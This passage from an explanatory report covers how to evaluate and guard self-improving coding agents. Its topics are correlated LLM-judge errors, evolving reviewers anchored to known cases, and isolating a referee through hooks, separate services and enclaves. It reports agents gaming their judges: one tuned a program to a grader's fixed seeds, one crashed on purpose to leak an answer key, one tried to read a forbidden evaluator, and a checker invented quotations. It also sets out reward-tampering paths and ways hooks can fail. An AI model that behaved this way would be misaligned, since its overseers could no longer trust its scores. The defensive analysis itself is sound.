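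People know things that no file contains, such as what a customer meant by a request. But experts often misjudge what will work. Park and Choi cite research by Kohavi and colleagues on online experiments. By some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible in those experiments left the measured outcome unchanged or made it worse. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary is also limited to the same information as a model that reads it.

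### When two judges miss the same fault

Adding a judge helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose two judges each miss a fraction e of bad changes. Score a judge 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Each score has mean e and variance e(1−e), so the correlation between the two judges' errors is

ρ = (P(both miss) − e²) / (e(1−e)).

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = e² + ρe(1−e).

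If two judges each miss 10% of bad changes (e = 0.1) and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of bad changes get past both. At a correlation of ρ = 0.6, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%, so the second judge catches only about a third of the bad changes that the first one misses. At ρ = 1, it catches none of them.

Further judges of the same kind add even less. If a single judge's error has variance σ², the average error of n judges, with every pair correlated at ρ, has variance σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

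m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

For five judges at ρ = 0.6, m is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more such judges cannot raise m above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes averages of errors that have equal variance or have been rescaled to have it. It doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, or the chance that every judge misses a fault, which matters if a single objection is enough to block a change. Suppose that in 60% of cases the judges all catch the fault or all miss it, and in the rest they err independently. Every pair then has ρ = 0.6. Two judges both miss 6.4% of bad changes and five judges all miss 6.0%, whereas five independent judges would all miss only 0.001%.

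### How alike the errors of language models are

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the analysis allowed for company and design. These percentages are not values of ρ, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong.

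Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues had one model judge the others by using its answers as the answer key, each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output too highly, extends to models that resemble the judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, as agreement beyond what two models of that accuracy would reach by chance. The marks and the similarity had an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects merit, since a more accurate model will also agree more with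 a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed statistically significant for every judge. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 72.0%, against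 71.8% for its best member, and on two further datasets the best member beat the panel. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss caused by correlation. Kohli reports that human annotators were equivalent to more independent judges, between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three datasets. This comparison may favor the humans, because the right answers were what most annotators had said.

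Choosing the strongest models as judges doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. The ten had an average ρ of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had an average ρ of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. Each of these three was right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons between two responses, and their few errors were mostly shared. For two judges with e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, the formula above predicts that both will miss about 7.4 times as often as independent judges would, and Hossain and colleagues measured 7.7 times.

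A higher effective number of judges doesn't always mean better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones and obtained the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges, but the group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models above. Voting can also discard correct answers that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

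### Where self-judging matched a formal check

A model can sometimes judge itself well enough to improve. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, the player can reach 19 with (7 × 3) − 2. A frozen copy of the same model marked each answer right or wrong, and these marks were the training reward. With the best of four judging prompts, performance rose by about 20% over the baseline, roughly the same gain as training with a formal verifier, a program that does the arithmetic.

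Countdown suits self-judging because checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and the answer contains everything the check requires, so no information is lost in the sense of the data-processing inequality. The judge also saw only the answer, with no commentary that might sway it. But under the three less explicit prompts, the model in training learned to fool the judge, and the reward it gave itself diverged from its true performance. Simonds and colleagues refined the prompt to reduce false approvals and used the formal verifier to see which prompts worked, so the verifier had already helped to test the judge by the time self-judging matched it.

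The method also worked on calculus, where checking is harder. The same small model wrote practice integrals, solved them and marked its own solutions. It reached 43% on problems from an MIT contest, just above GPT-4o's 42%, then levelled off, probably because the judge stayed frozen. On an easier set of integrals with known solutions, the judge's false approval and false rejection rates were each about 10%, and false approvals gradually became more common. Training can tolerate some wrong marks because chance errors partly cancel over many examples, but they can't cancel when a referee makes a single decision to approve or refuse one harness.

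Some software repairs can be checked completely, as Countdown answers can. If an input crashes a program, anyone can run the patched program on that input and see whether it still crashes. Most repairs have no such complete check.

### What to add to the bug-fixing agent's review

The most useful addition for this agent is probably a set of past bugs for which engineers have already established the correct behaviour. Code outside the agent's control would run each candidate harness on these bugs and check the repairs, which could give a result before the new version goes into use. Production records are closer to what customers care about, but a reopened bug report may take weeks to appear, and by then the agent may have replaced its harness several times.

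Even a fairly weak check of this kind can help more than another reviewer. For illustration, suppose the present reviewer misses 10% of bad harnesses, and an objection from either the reviewer or the added check blocks a version. If their miss rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a bad harness is e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂)).

| Added check | Its own miss rate | ρ with the reviewer | Both miss |
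|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the reviewer | 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| Another company's model | 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Past bugs with known answers | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |

Only the 0.56 was measured, and it comes from Hossain and colleagues' comparisons of responses. Checking against past bugs misses twice as many bad harnesses as the reviewer does, but mostly different ones. Using both checks produces more false alarms, since either one may wrongly reject a good harness.

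A second copy of the reviewer helps least because it reads the same account and has the same blind spots. Even retraining may not change this much. When Hossain and colleagues added a judge that differed from an existing one only in its random training seed, the group's effective number of judges rose by just 0.11. A second copy may even do harm if the team treats its approval as independent and checks less carefully.

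The team can also use the past bugs to test the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors that judges share. If the known cases show that the reviewer keeps approving patches that silence an error message without fixing the bug, the team has found a blind spot that agreement between two copies of the reviewer would have hidden. The set can still be useful if a few of its answers are wrong. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their reference answers, their estimate of ρ moved only from 0.208 to 0.226.

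The set is still useful only to the extent that it resembles the agent's current work. If most of the old bugs were crashes, a harness could do well on them and still produce patches that silently corrupt data. Production records can reveal some of these failures later. Once an engineer has established what the program should have done, the team can add the bug to the set.

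## Changing the standard as the system improves

A set of past bugs becomes less useful as the agent gets better at repairing them. If the old harness repairs 98% of the bugs and a new one repairs 99%, each would have to attempt about 1,200 bugs before the difference reached two standard errors. Once both repair every bug, their scores are identical. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an AI judge. A reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 papers that a writing program submitted for scoring. In *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge news page about the project, Iacob argues that a fixed test becomes a ceiling because it defines what counts as progress.

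A test that changes with the system has the opposite problem, evaluator drift, in which the standard of judgment changes and scores from different times are no longer comparable. If the bug-fixing agent's reviewer starts to overlook slow code, approvals will rise even though the patches are as slow as before. The pass rate may also rise only because the agent has learned to convince the judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a self-play experiment by Zhou in which an AI judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while hidden accuracy stayed at 0.20.

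Designers let the judge change but tie it to something it doesn't control. For example, *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the models that set and solve problems, because a fixed judge would limit their progress. The judge learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but its own scores don't decide which answer counts as better. The Red Queen Gödel Machine ties its judges to an anchor instead.

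### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a judge

The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, in which each species adapts to competitors that are evolving too. The program extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method and keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace has agents that do the task, evaluators that judge the results, and a meta-agent that edits the code of both. Only the scoring and orchestration harness stays fixed.

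When the task is writing papers, the evaluator is a reviewer that accepts or rejects them. The anchor consists of 100 papers with known decisions, half accepted and half rejected. The meta-agent never sees results from this set. The search then goes through a repeating cycle:

1. It freezes one reviewer for a period called an epoch. That reviewer grades every writer in the archive, so all the grades in an epoch follow one standard.
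2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent produces edited reviewers, and the harness tests these challengers on the anchor.
3. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the highest lower confidence bound on the anchor takes over. The current reviewer wins ties.
4. If the reviewer changes, the harness erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers, and the new reviewer grades them again if the search returns to their writers.
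5. The next checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations in total as the last.

The lower confidence bound prevents a challenger from winning on a short lucky streak. A reviewer that has judged S anchor papers correctly and F incorrectly gets a score equal to the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how plausible each level of accuracy is, given that record. A reviewer that is right on all 5 papers scores 0.61. One that is right on 45 of 50 papers scores 0.80 and takes over.

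Some error remains. Let Q be a reviewer's exact accuracy on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. Then

Q(chosen reviewer) ≥ Q(best candidate) − 2η,

because the estimate may overstate the chosen reviewer's accuracy by η and understate the best candidate's by η. The current reviewer is always a candidate, so a replacement can lower accuracy on the anchor by at most 2η. Small losses could still add up over several replacements if the estimates are noisy.

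Erasing old scores keeps the search from favouring writers that faced a more lenient reviewer. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of the archive barely changed after a replacement (a rank correlation of at least 0.90), so the new standard had little influence on the search. Their results don't clearly show that erasure produced better reviewers. Reviewers' accuracy on the anchor was 95.0% with erasure and 92.9% without, a difference well within the margins of error.

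The growing gaps between checkpoints limit how much old work must be graded again. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the doubling schedule requires at most 24,576 repeat judgments, even if every old result needs a new grade at every checkpoint. A checkpoint every 100 evaluations could require about 750,000.

### What the changing standard gained

Iacob and colleagues compared this search with one that kept its evaluators frozen.

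| Task and measure | Frozen evaluator | Changing evaluator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot coding, tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks with executable tests |
| DeepSWE coding, tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks with executable tests |
| Papers accepted, on average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 100 papers, four AI reviewers |
| Proofs given full credit | 45.0% | 48.3% | 20 problems, three AI graders |

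The coding gains amount to three more tasks on Polyglot and two more on DeepSWE. On Polyglot, the search with a changing reviewer used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On DeepSWE, it used more tokens before it generated its best coder, 587 million compared with 429 million.

The result for papers is larger, but one of the four AI reviewers on the panel came from the same search as the winning writer. Without that reviewer, the averages are 42.0% and 25.7%, so the winning writer still leads. However, no human judged the papers. The four reviewers also had very different standards, accepting between 2% and 81% of the same writer's papers.

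The results for proofs are mixed. A hand-built pipeline for Olympiad problems received full credit for 55.0% of its proofs, compared with 48.3% for the best evolved prover. The evolved prover had the higher mean score, 4.33 out of 7 against 4.07, because more of its proofs were nearly complete. However, one of the three graders had evolved alongside this prover. Iacob and colleagues report that without that grader's scores, the means were 4.03 for the evolved prover and 4.08 for the hand-built pipeline.

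A better score on the anchor does not guarantee a useful judge either. The DeepSWE search replaced its code reviewer 11 times. Six of the promoted reviewers accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The final reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also rejected about two-thirds of the patches that passed. The search generated its best coder after the third replacement, when the current reviewer still approved nearly everything, so it is hard to credit the reviewers' verdicts for the coder's lead. Work on the reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both roles used.

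### What an anchor can't teach

Iacob and colleagues point out that the anchor limits what evaluator evolution can achieve. Evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and even a good anchor, which keeps them accurate, confines them to the distinctions it contains. For instance, if the bug-fixing agent's reviewer were anchored to a set of old crashes, it would never learn from them to look for silent data corruption.

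Further improvement has to come from another objective. Iacob and colleagues tried one after finding that the reviewer from the frozen-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. After replacing a reviewer, their search collected the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The selected reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of machine-written ones. Its accuracy on the human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

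This removed the difference in acceptance rates, but nobody had established that the collected papers deserved rejection. Equal rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good. A team that rewarded its reviewer for rejecting previously approved patches would also be assuming that those patches deserved rejection, and should first find out which ones were bad.

Iacob and colleagues describe *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as the work closest to theirs. It evolves evaluation metrics together with an agent's skills and, by their account, shows that an anchor keeps the metrics reliable.

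An anchor's size matters as well as its coverage. An anchor of ten items could expose a badly broken metric but couldn't reliably rank two decent ones. If each item is either right or wrong, a metric that is right 70% of the time will get at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time, so a loop that tries many metrics will soon find one that scores well by luck. A second set of known answers that the loop never reads can expose such lucky scores, but it loses that value if the team starts choosing metrics by their results on it.

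### A judge that trains on its own marks

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for keeping evaluation inside the loop. It describes training a language model to judge responses against lists of criteria. The judge explains its reasoning and answers yes or no on each criterion. A copy of the model then scores that reasoning from 0 to 4, and this score is the judge's only reward. After each training step, the copy is updated to match the judge. The reward uses no human labels or stronger models.

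An earlier design in which the checker also answered yes or no didn't work. Training made the judge answer yes more often, and since the checker had the same weights, it did too. The reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy stayed at about 0.73. When the checker gave a numerical score instead, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 0.724 to 0.787. Judge and checker still shared a model, so their errors were probably highly correlated, but changing the form of the answer had removed one way to raise the reward without improving accuracy.

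Liu and colleagues claim that a judge and checker that improve together outperform both frozen checkers and external ones. Their results for a 9-billion-parameter model support only part of this claim. Each cell in the table gives the result at the selected checkpoint and then at the end of training. The first three rows show accuracy in percent, and the last shows correlation with human ratings.

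| Test of the judge | Checker improves with the judge | Checker is a frozen copy | Checker is an external model, three times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | 73.7, 75.9 | 62.7, 61.3 | 73.1, 72.4 |
| HealthBench | 85.9, 82.9 | 85.0, 76.0 | 79.8, 79.7 |
| RubricBench | 79.1, 77.8 | 76.5, 77.8 | 79.9, 79.4 |
| CheckEval | 0.441, 0.345 | 0.442, 0.454 | 0.471, 0.459 |

At the selected checkpoint, the improving copy beat the frozen one on three measures and matched it on CheckEval. It clearly beat the external model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but was slightly behind on RubricBench and further behind on CheckEval. By the end of training, the external model's results had barely changed, while the improving copy's had fallen on all three outside benchmarks. Self-checking could compete with an external checker, but its results depended much more on stopping training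 at the right time.

Liu and colleagues decided when to stop with the help of 100 prompts whose labels people had verified. They combined the judge's accuracy A with the checker's average error e, expressed as a fraction of the scoring scale:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3.

The checker's error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and the errors in both scores can add up. V peaked at 0.74 near step 130 of 200. By step 200, the judge's accuracy on the hard criteria had risen from 73.7% to 75.9%, but the checker's average error had grown from 1.03 to 1.32 points, which brings V down to about 0.70. On the full lists of criteria for the same prompts, the judge's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.7%, below the 92.1% it had before training.

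Anyone who watched only accuracy on the hard criteria would have chosen step 180, after the other results had started to fall. By then the checker was giving mediocre reasoning a 3 or 4, and it sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. People therefore still supplied the evidence for when to stop, though none of the reward, and they fixed the criteria and the checker's instructions in advance. These results support letting a judge train itself between outside checks, but they don't show that the checks are unnecessary.

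### Who may change the standard

The University of Cambridge's 2026 technical post on the Red Queen system, *who evaluates the evaluator*, argues that evaluation should improve automatically as the system does. This can work if the agent controls neither the anchor nor the replacement rule. Lin and colleagues set a similar boundary in their system. The agent's and evaluator's instructions, working rubrics and skills could change, but the permissions, the acceptance rules and the instructions for the editor, selector and reviewer stayed fixed.

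The bug-fixing agent's team could divide the decisions like this:

| Proposed change | Who may propose it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's prompt or model | Anyone, including the agent | A fixed rule that code outside the agent's control applies to the anchor |
| A new case for the anchor | Anyone, including the agent | An engineer who has independently established the correct behaviour |
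| The replacement rule, or removal of a case | The team | The referee |

The agent can usefully propose changes because it sees many failures, and a proposal does no harm until someone adopts it. Letting the agent remove cases would be riskier, because it could raise its score by dropping the bugs it can't repair. The referee doesn't need to read every new prompt, but it should decide any change to how the team chooses prompts.

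Each proposal should name the fault it corrects and some saved patches whose verdicts ought to change. The team should write this down before running the new reviewer, so that nobody can invent a reason for the scores afterwards. It should also not replace the reviewer and the harness in the same step. If a new harness is waiting for approval, the current reviewer should judge it first. Otherwise the agent could propose a weak harness together with a reviewer that would approve it.

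*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists held-out evaluation, regression testing, version isolation and rollback as requirements for systems that modify themselves. The same precautions apply to the reviewer. Keeping the old reviewer working also allows a later comparison of the old and new standards.

### Rescoring saved versions

The team runs the old and new reviewers on the same saved patches to separate drift from improvement. In this illustrative example, the team adopted harnesses 1 and 2 under the old reviewer, then changed the reviewer and adopted harness 3. Each reviewer's column shows the share of 200 patches that reviewer approves. The anchor column shows the share of 200 past bugs that each harness repairs.

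| Saved version | Reported at the time | Old reviewer | New reviewer | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | 60% | 60% | 72% | 55% |
| Harness 2 | 64% | 64% | 76% | 59% |
| Harness 3 | 81% | 64% | 81% | 58% |

The reported score rose by 21 points, from 60% to 81%. But the new reviewer gives the unchanged harness 1 a score of 72%, so 12 of those points come from the change of reviewer. The other 9 are the difference between harnesses 1 and 3 under the new reviewer, compared with only 4 under the old one.

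The new reviewer scores harness 3 five points above harness 2, while the old reviewer scores them the same. Perhaps harness 3 fixed something that the old reviewer couldn't detect, or perhaps it writes patches that the new reviewer overrates. The anchor shows no gain, which favours the second explanation unless the past bugs lack the kind of fault that harness 3 learned to repair. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the team should compare the versions task by task before trusting differences this small.

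Real changes of grader can shift scores just as much. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from another model family ranked the coding agents in the same order as the original grader but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Switching to that grader between versions would have made an unchanged agent appear to improve by that much. Agreement on the order also doesn't guarantee that a grader can track improvement. A grader that read only the agents' accounts of their work kept the same order, but its scores were bunched between 0.90 and 1.00, which left little room to register further improvement.

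The team can rescore only if it has kept the right material. *Benchmark Factory* hadn't stored the agents' patches, so it had to rerun the models on 56 tasks before rescoring. For each version, the bug-fixing team should save the patches, the task descriptions and the verdicts, along with the reviewer's prompt, code and exact model version. It should also run the old reviewer twice on the same patches, because an AI judge may change its verdict even if its standard hasn't changed. If the provider updates or withdraws the model, the old reviewer may no longer be available, leaving the team with only the anchor to connect old scores to new ones.

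An engineer should then examine the patches the two reviewers disagree on, starting with those from harness 3. Running the software may settle some cases, and others may need a decision about what customers expect. Once the engineer has established the right answers, some patches can join the anchor and the rest can go into a held-out set. Until then, the team shouldn't count harness 3's extra 5 points as progress.

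## Keeping the judged system from reading or changing its referee

The bug-fixing team's past bugs and held-out patches can expose a bad harness only while the agent can't read or change them. If the agent can read them, it can write a harness that repairs those bugs and few others. If it can change them, or the script that counts the repairs, it can raise the count without repairing anything.

Some systems restrict agents' ability to edit their grader but let them read it. One example is CORAL, in which coding agents improve programs over many rounds. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined CORAL's released code and found that every agent can read its grader's source code. The agents' instructions invite them to read it. In sessions that run inside a container, agents can't edit the grader but can still read it.

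### What happened when agents could read the evaluator

Ai and colleagues built EvoTrias, a plug-in that turns a coding agent into a system that searches for better programs. One part chooses which earlier programs to build on, a coding agent writes the next program, and a private evaluator scores it. To measure the value of keeping the evaluator private, they tested EvoTrias, CORAL with one agent, and CORAL with four agents. They ran each system three times with the evaluator's source exposed and three times with it protected.

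The task was to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The evaluator scored each program on five fixed signals, combining several measures such as smoothness and tracking error. Afterwards, the researchers scored each final program on 25 new signals from the same five families and on 20 signals that included new families and new kinds of noise.

| System | Evaluator | Original signals | New signals, same families | New kinds of signal |
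|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Exposure raised the score on the original signals by 0.093 on average, but by about 0.052 on new signals from the same families and only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. Just over half of the improvement therefore carried over to similar signals, and almost none to new kinds.

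The single-agent version of CORAL kept a gain of 0.066 on new kinds of signal, while the other two systems each lost 0.020. An evaluator's source code shows which cases it uses and what the score rewards, and knowing what the score rewards can lead to a better program. Single-agent CORAL had the lowest scores without this knowledge, so it may have had the most to gain from it. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since single-agent CORAL's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.059 in another comparison on this task.

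The change in how well the original score predicted performance elsewhere is clearer. When the evaluator was exposed, all three systems scored about 0.08 to 0.09 lower on new kinds of signal than on the original ones. When it was protected, the two scores differed by at most 0.025, so the original score was a fair guide.

One program from an exposed CORAL run shows how the gap can arise. It identified which of the five families each signal belonged to and applied a filter tuned for that family. According to its comments, the tuning used the grader's fixed random seeds. It also set the last output value so that one penalty was always zero. The program did not change the evaluator, and it scored 0.81 on the original signals and 0.69 on new kinds.

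The exposed systems' prompts pointed them to the evaluator's source and encouraged them to read it. An agent that had access to the source without such prompting might gain less.

Exposure changed scores by less than 1% in circle packing, where a program must fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. The evaluator tests the arrangement the task asks for, so a program can't do well on the test and badly on the real problem. Secrecy matters when a score on a few cases is used to estimate performance on many others, as with a harness that will repair bugs nobody has reported yet.

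### Publish the rule and hide the cases

EvoTrias keeps only its evaluator's code and cases private. Its public contract gives the objective, the constraints, the meaning of each measure and the limits on time and budget. The bug-fixing agent could likewise know that a repair must remove the fault, pass the existing tests and finish within a time limit. It doesn't need to know which 200 past bugs the referee will use.

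The referee's answers can still reveal something about the hidden cases. Each accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information, so 50 verdicts carry at most 50 bits. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values, so it can carry up to about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), and 50 such scores can carry up to about 500. An agent often learns less than this because it can predict the result. The higher limit for scores helps explain why Guo and colleagues' referee worked less well when it showed agents its numerical scores. These limits also suggest that the team should count the verdicts it gives and replace some of the hidden bugs from time to time.

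### Instruction, isolation and enforcement

EvoTrias protects its evaluator in three ways. The simplest is an instruction in every prompt not to read the evaluator. This takes almost no effort to add and may prevent casual reading, but it works only if the agent complies. In one circle-packing run, an agent tried to open the evaluator's source despite the instruction, and another safeguard stopped it.

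Isolation means running the evaluator in a separate service that accepts a program and returns a result. The agent can't open the evaluator's files because they aren't in its environment. EvoTrias uses isolation only where the benchmark allows it, so some tasks aren't covered. The service must also run code that the agent wrote, and its output may leak information.

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark with this difficulty. An agent develops a program in one container, and a second container holds the answers, runs the submitted program and returns limited feedback. The agent's code therefore runs in the same container as the answers. The solver mentioned earlier, which crashed on purpose to leak the answer key, exploited this feedback. As a further precaution, the evaluation service runs the final test questions only for someone with a secret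 key, which enters the agent's container only after development has ended. By then the agent can no longer use anything it learns to improve its program.

EvoTrias enforces its restrictions with hooks, small programs that inspect each action before the coding agent carries it out. They block any attempt to read or search the evaluator's files. They also let the agent use the command line only to run the evaluator on its own task and to create its own directories. A hook blocked the attempted read in the circle-packing run.

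Hooks can also fail to stop a forbidden action. If one rule crashes, EvoTrias logs the error, skips that rule and runs the rest. If the whole check times out, no rules run. The action may then depend on the coding agent's ordinary permission settings, which could allow it. Hooks of this kind check the command that starts a program but not every file the program opens afterwards. The permitted command runs the agent's own code, so without an isolated service that code might open the evaluator's source.

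The bug-fixing team should therefore start with isolation, because it still works when an agent ignores its instructions or a hook fails. Hooks are useful for catching and recording attempts to read or change the referee.

### How an agent can change its own score

Reward tampering occurs when an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. The analysis goes back to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows show which things affect which others. For the bug-fixing agent, at least three paths lead to a higher count of successful repairs:

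- agent → better patches → count
- agent → scoring script → count
- agent → file of test results → scoring script → count

The agent should be able to raise its score only by writing better patches, so the referee's designer has to take away its permission to write to the script and the results file. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's motives, which nobody can check reliably.

Tampering doesn't require an intention to cheat either. Suppose a new harness drops every repair task that runs out of time, perhaps because its author wanted tidier logs. The success rate rises because the harness no longer counts the hardest tasks, and a loop that keeps whatever scores best will keep the change. Auditors can look for this kind of harness tampering later, but it is better not to let the harness under test count its own results.

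EvoTrias closes one of these paths by giving agents no way to report a score. When an agent records an attempt, the system takes the score from the evaluator's results file and ignores anything the agent claims, so the protection depends on who can write to that file.

### What a reference monitor requires

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem when users began to share machines. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computers. Anderson found that the operating systems of the time gave some protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack. A hostile user who could program the machine could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls.

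Anderson considered the weakness most serious where users wrote their own programs, as a coding agent does. Most installations avoided the problem by admitting only users with the same clearance. A team that gives its referee a separate machine makes much the same choice.

The Air Force's work in this period led to the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to access a file or other resource. Its three requirements also apply to a referee for the bug-fixing agent.

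**The referee must always be invoked.** No new harness may run on real repositories until the referee has approved it. If the agent can restart itself from a file in its own directory, it can skip the referee even if it can't change the referee's code.

**The judged system must not be able to alter its referee.** The protected parts include the referee's code, cases and records, as well as less obvious things, such as the setting that determines which server the harness queries for a verdict.

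The referee must be small enough for someone to read and test all of it. A short script that runs the past bugs and compares the results with known answers can meet this requirement. A language model can't, because nobody can check what its billions of weights will do in every case. The AI reviewer can therefore give advice, but a simple program should control whether a harness goes into use.

### Whether the referee can share the agent's machine

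A referee that runs under the agent's own user account fails the second requirement, because the agent can overwrite any file that the account can write to. A separate account or container is better, but the operating system then has to keep the agent and the referee apart. A modern operating system has millions of lines of code, so nobody can verify all of it, and one exploitable flaw may be enough to let the agent reach the referee.

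A carefully designed runtime can reduce what the team has to trust. L3M, the agent runtime with machine-checked proofs described earlier, by Eisenach and colleagues, applies separation of duties, which means that anyone who can produce an effect may not also authorise it. For example, an agent may edit a Makefile, which contains instructions for building software, but only a human can approve it. The approval is tied to a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact text the human read, so any later edit cancels the approval.

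L3M sends risky actions to a second model that has no tools of its own, and some of them then go to a human. A theorem shows that, under the default settings, this review can't be skipped for any tool whose effects are neither reversible nor confined in advance. This is close to the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. But the theorem is about L3M's code, so it doesn't show that the second model will judge well or that the underlying operating system is sound.

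Hardware isolation is the best argument for letting the referee share a machine with the agent. Some processors can run a program in a protected region of memory, often called an enclave, which the operating system and other programs can't normally read or alter. The referee could run there even if the agent gained full control of the operating system.

The team also needs to know that the enclave contains the real referee and not a copy that approves everything. Attestation allows a computer elsewhere to check this:

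1. The checking computer sends a new random number.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the code that it loaded into the enclave.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key protected by the hardware.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the referee code which the team has read.

The random number prevents the agent from replaying an old answer. The signed message can also include an encryption key created inside the enclave. The team can encrypt the past bugs with that key before sending them, so software outside the enclave will see only encrypted data.

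This mostly meets the requirement that the referee be protected from alteration. It also leaves less code to verify, because the team doesn't have to trust the whole operating system. But whoever controls the operating system can still bypass the referee by not starting the enclave. The server that releases new harnesses must therefore refuse any version without a signed approval, and the agent must not control that server.

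Attestation shows which code the processor loaded, but not whether that code judges correctly. Attackers have also extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing. An agent that controls the rest of the machine could feed the referee false test results or restore an old copy of its saved records. The referee shouldn't run the agent's patches in its own enclave, because that enclave also holds the answers.

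So a referee can share the agent's machine if it is a small, predictable program in an enclave and something outside the agent's control requires the referee's signature. This may be worth the effort when a customer's code must stay on a particular machine. Otherwise, a scoring server that the agent has no login for is simpler and easier for the team to check.

### A protected scorer can still be wrong

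*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit much of its own harness. Its prompts, tools and improvement procedure belong to a "genome" that the system may change. A separate "kernel" holds the scorers, hidden data, records and spending limits, and the agent can't write to it. The kernel scores every solution in a separate sandbox and records the agent's tool calls itself. It rejects any change to the genome that alters even one byte of a kernel file.

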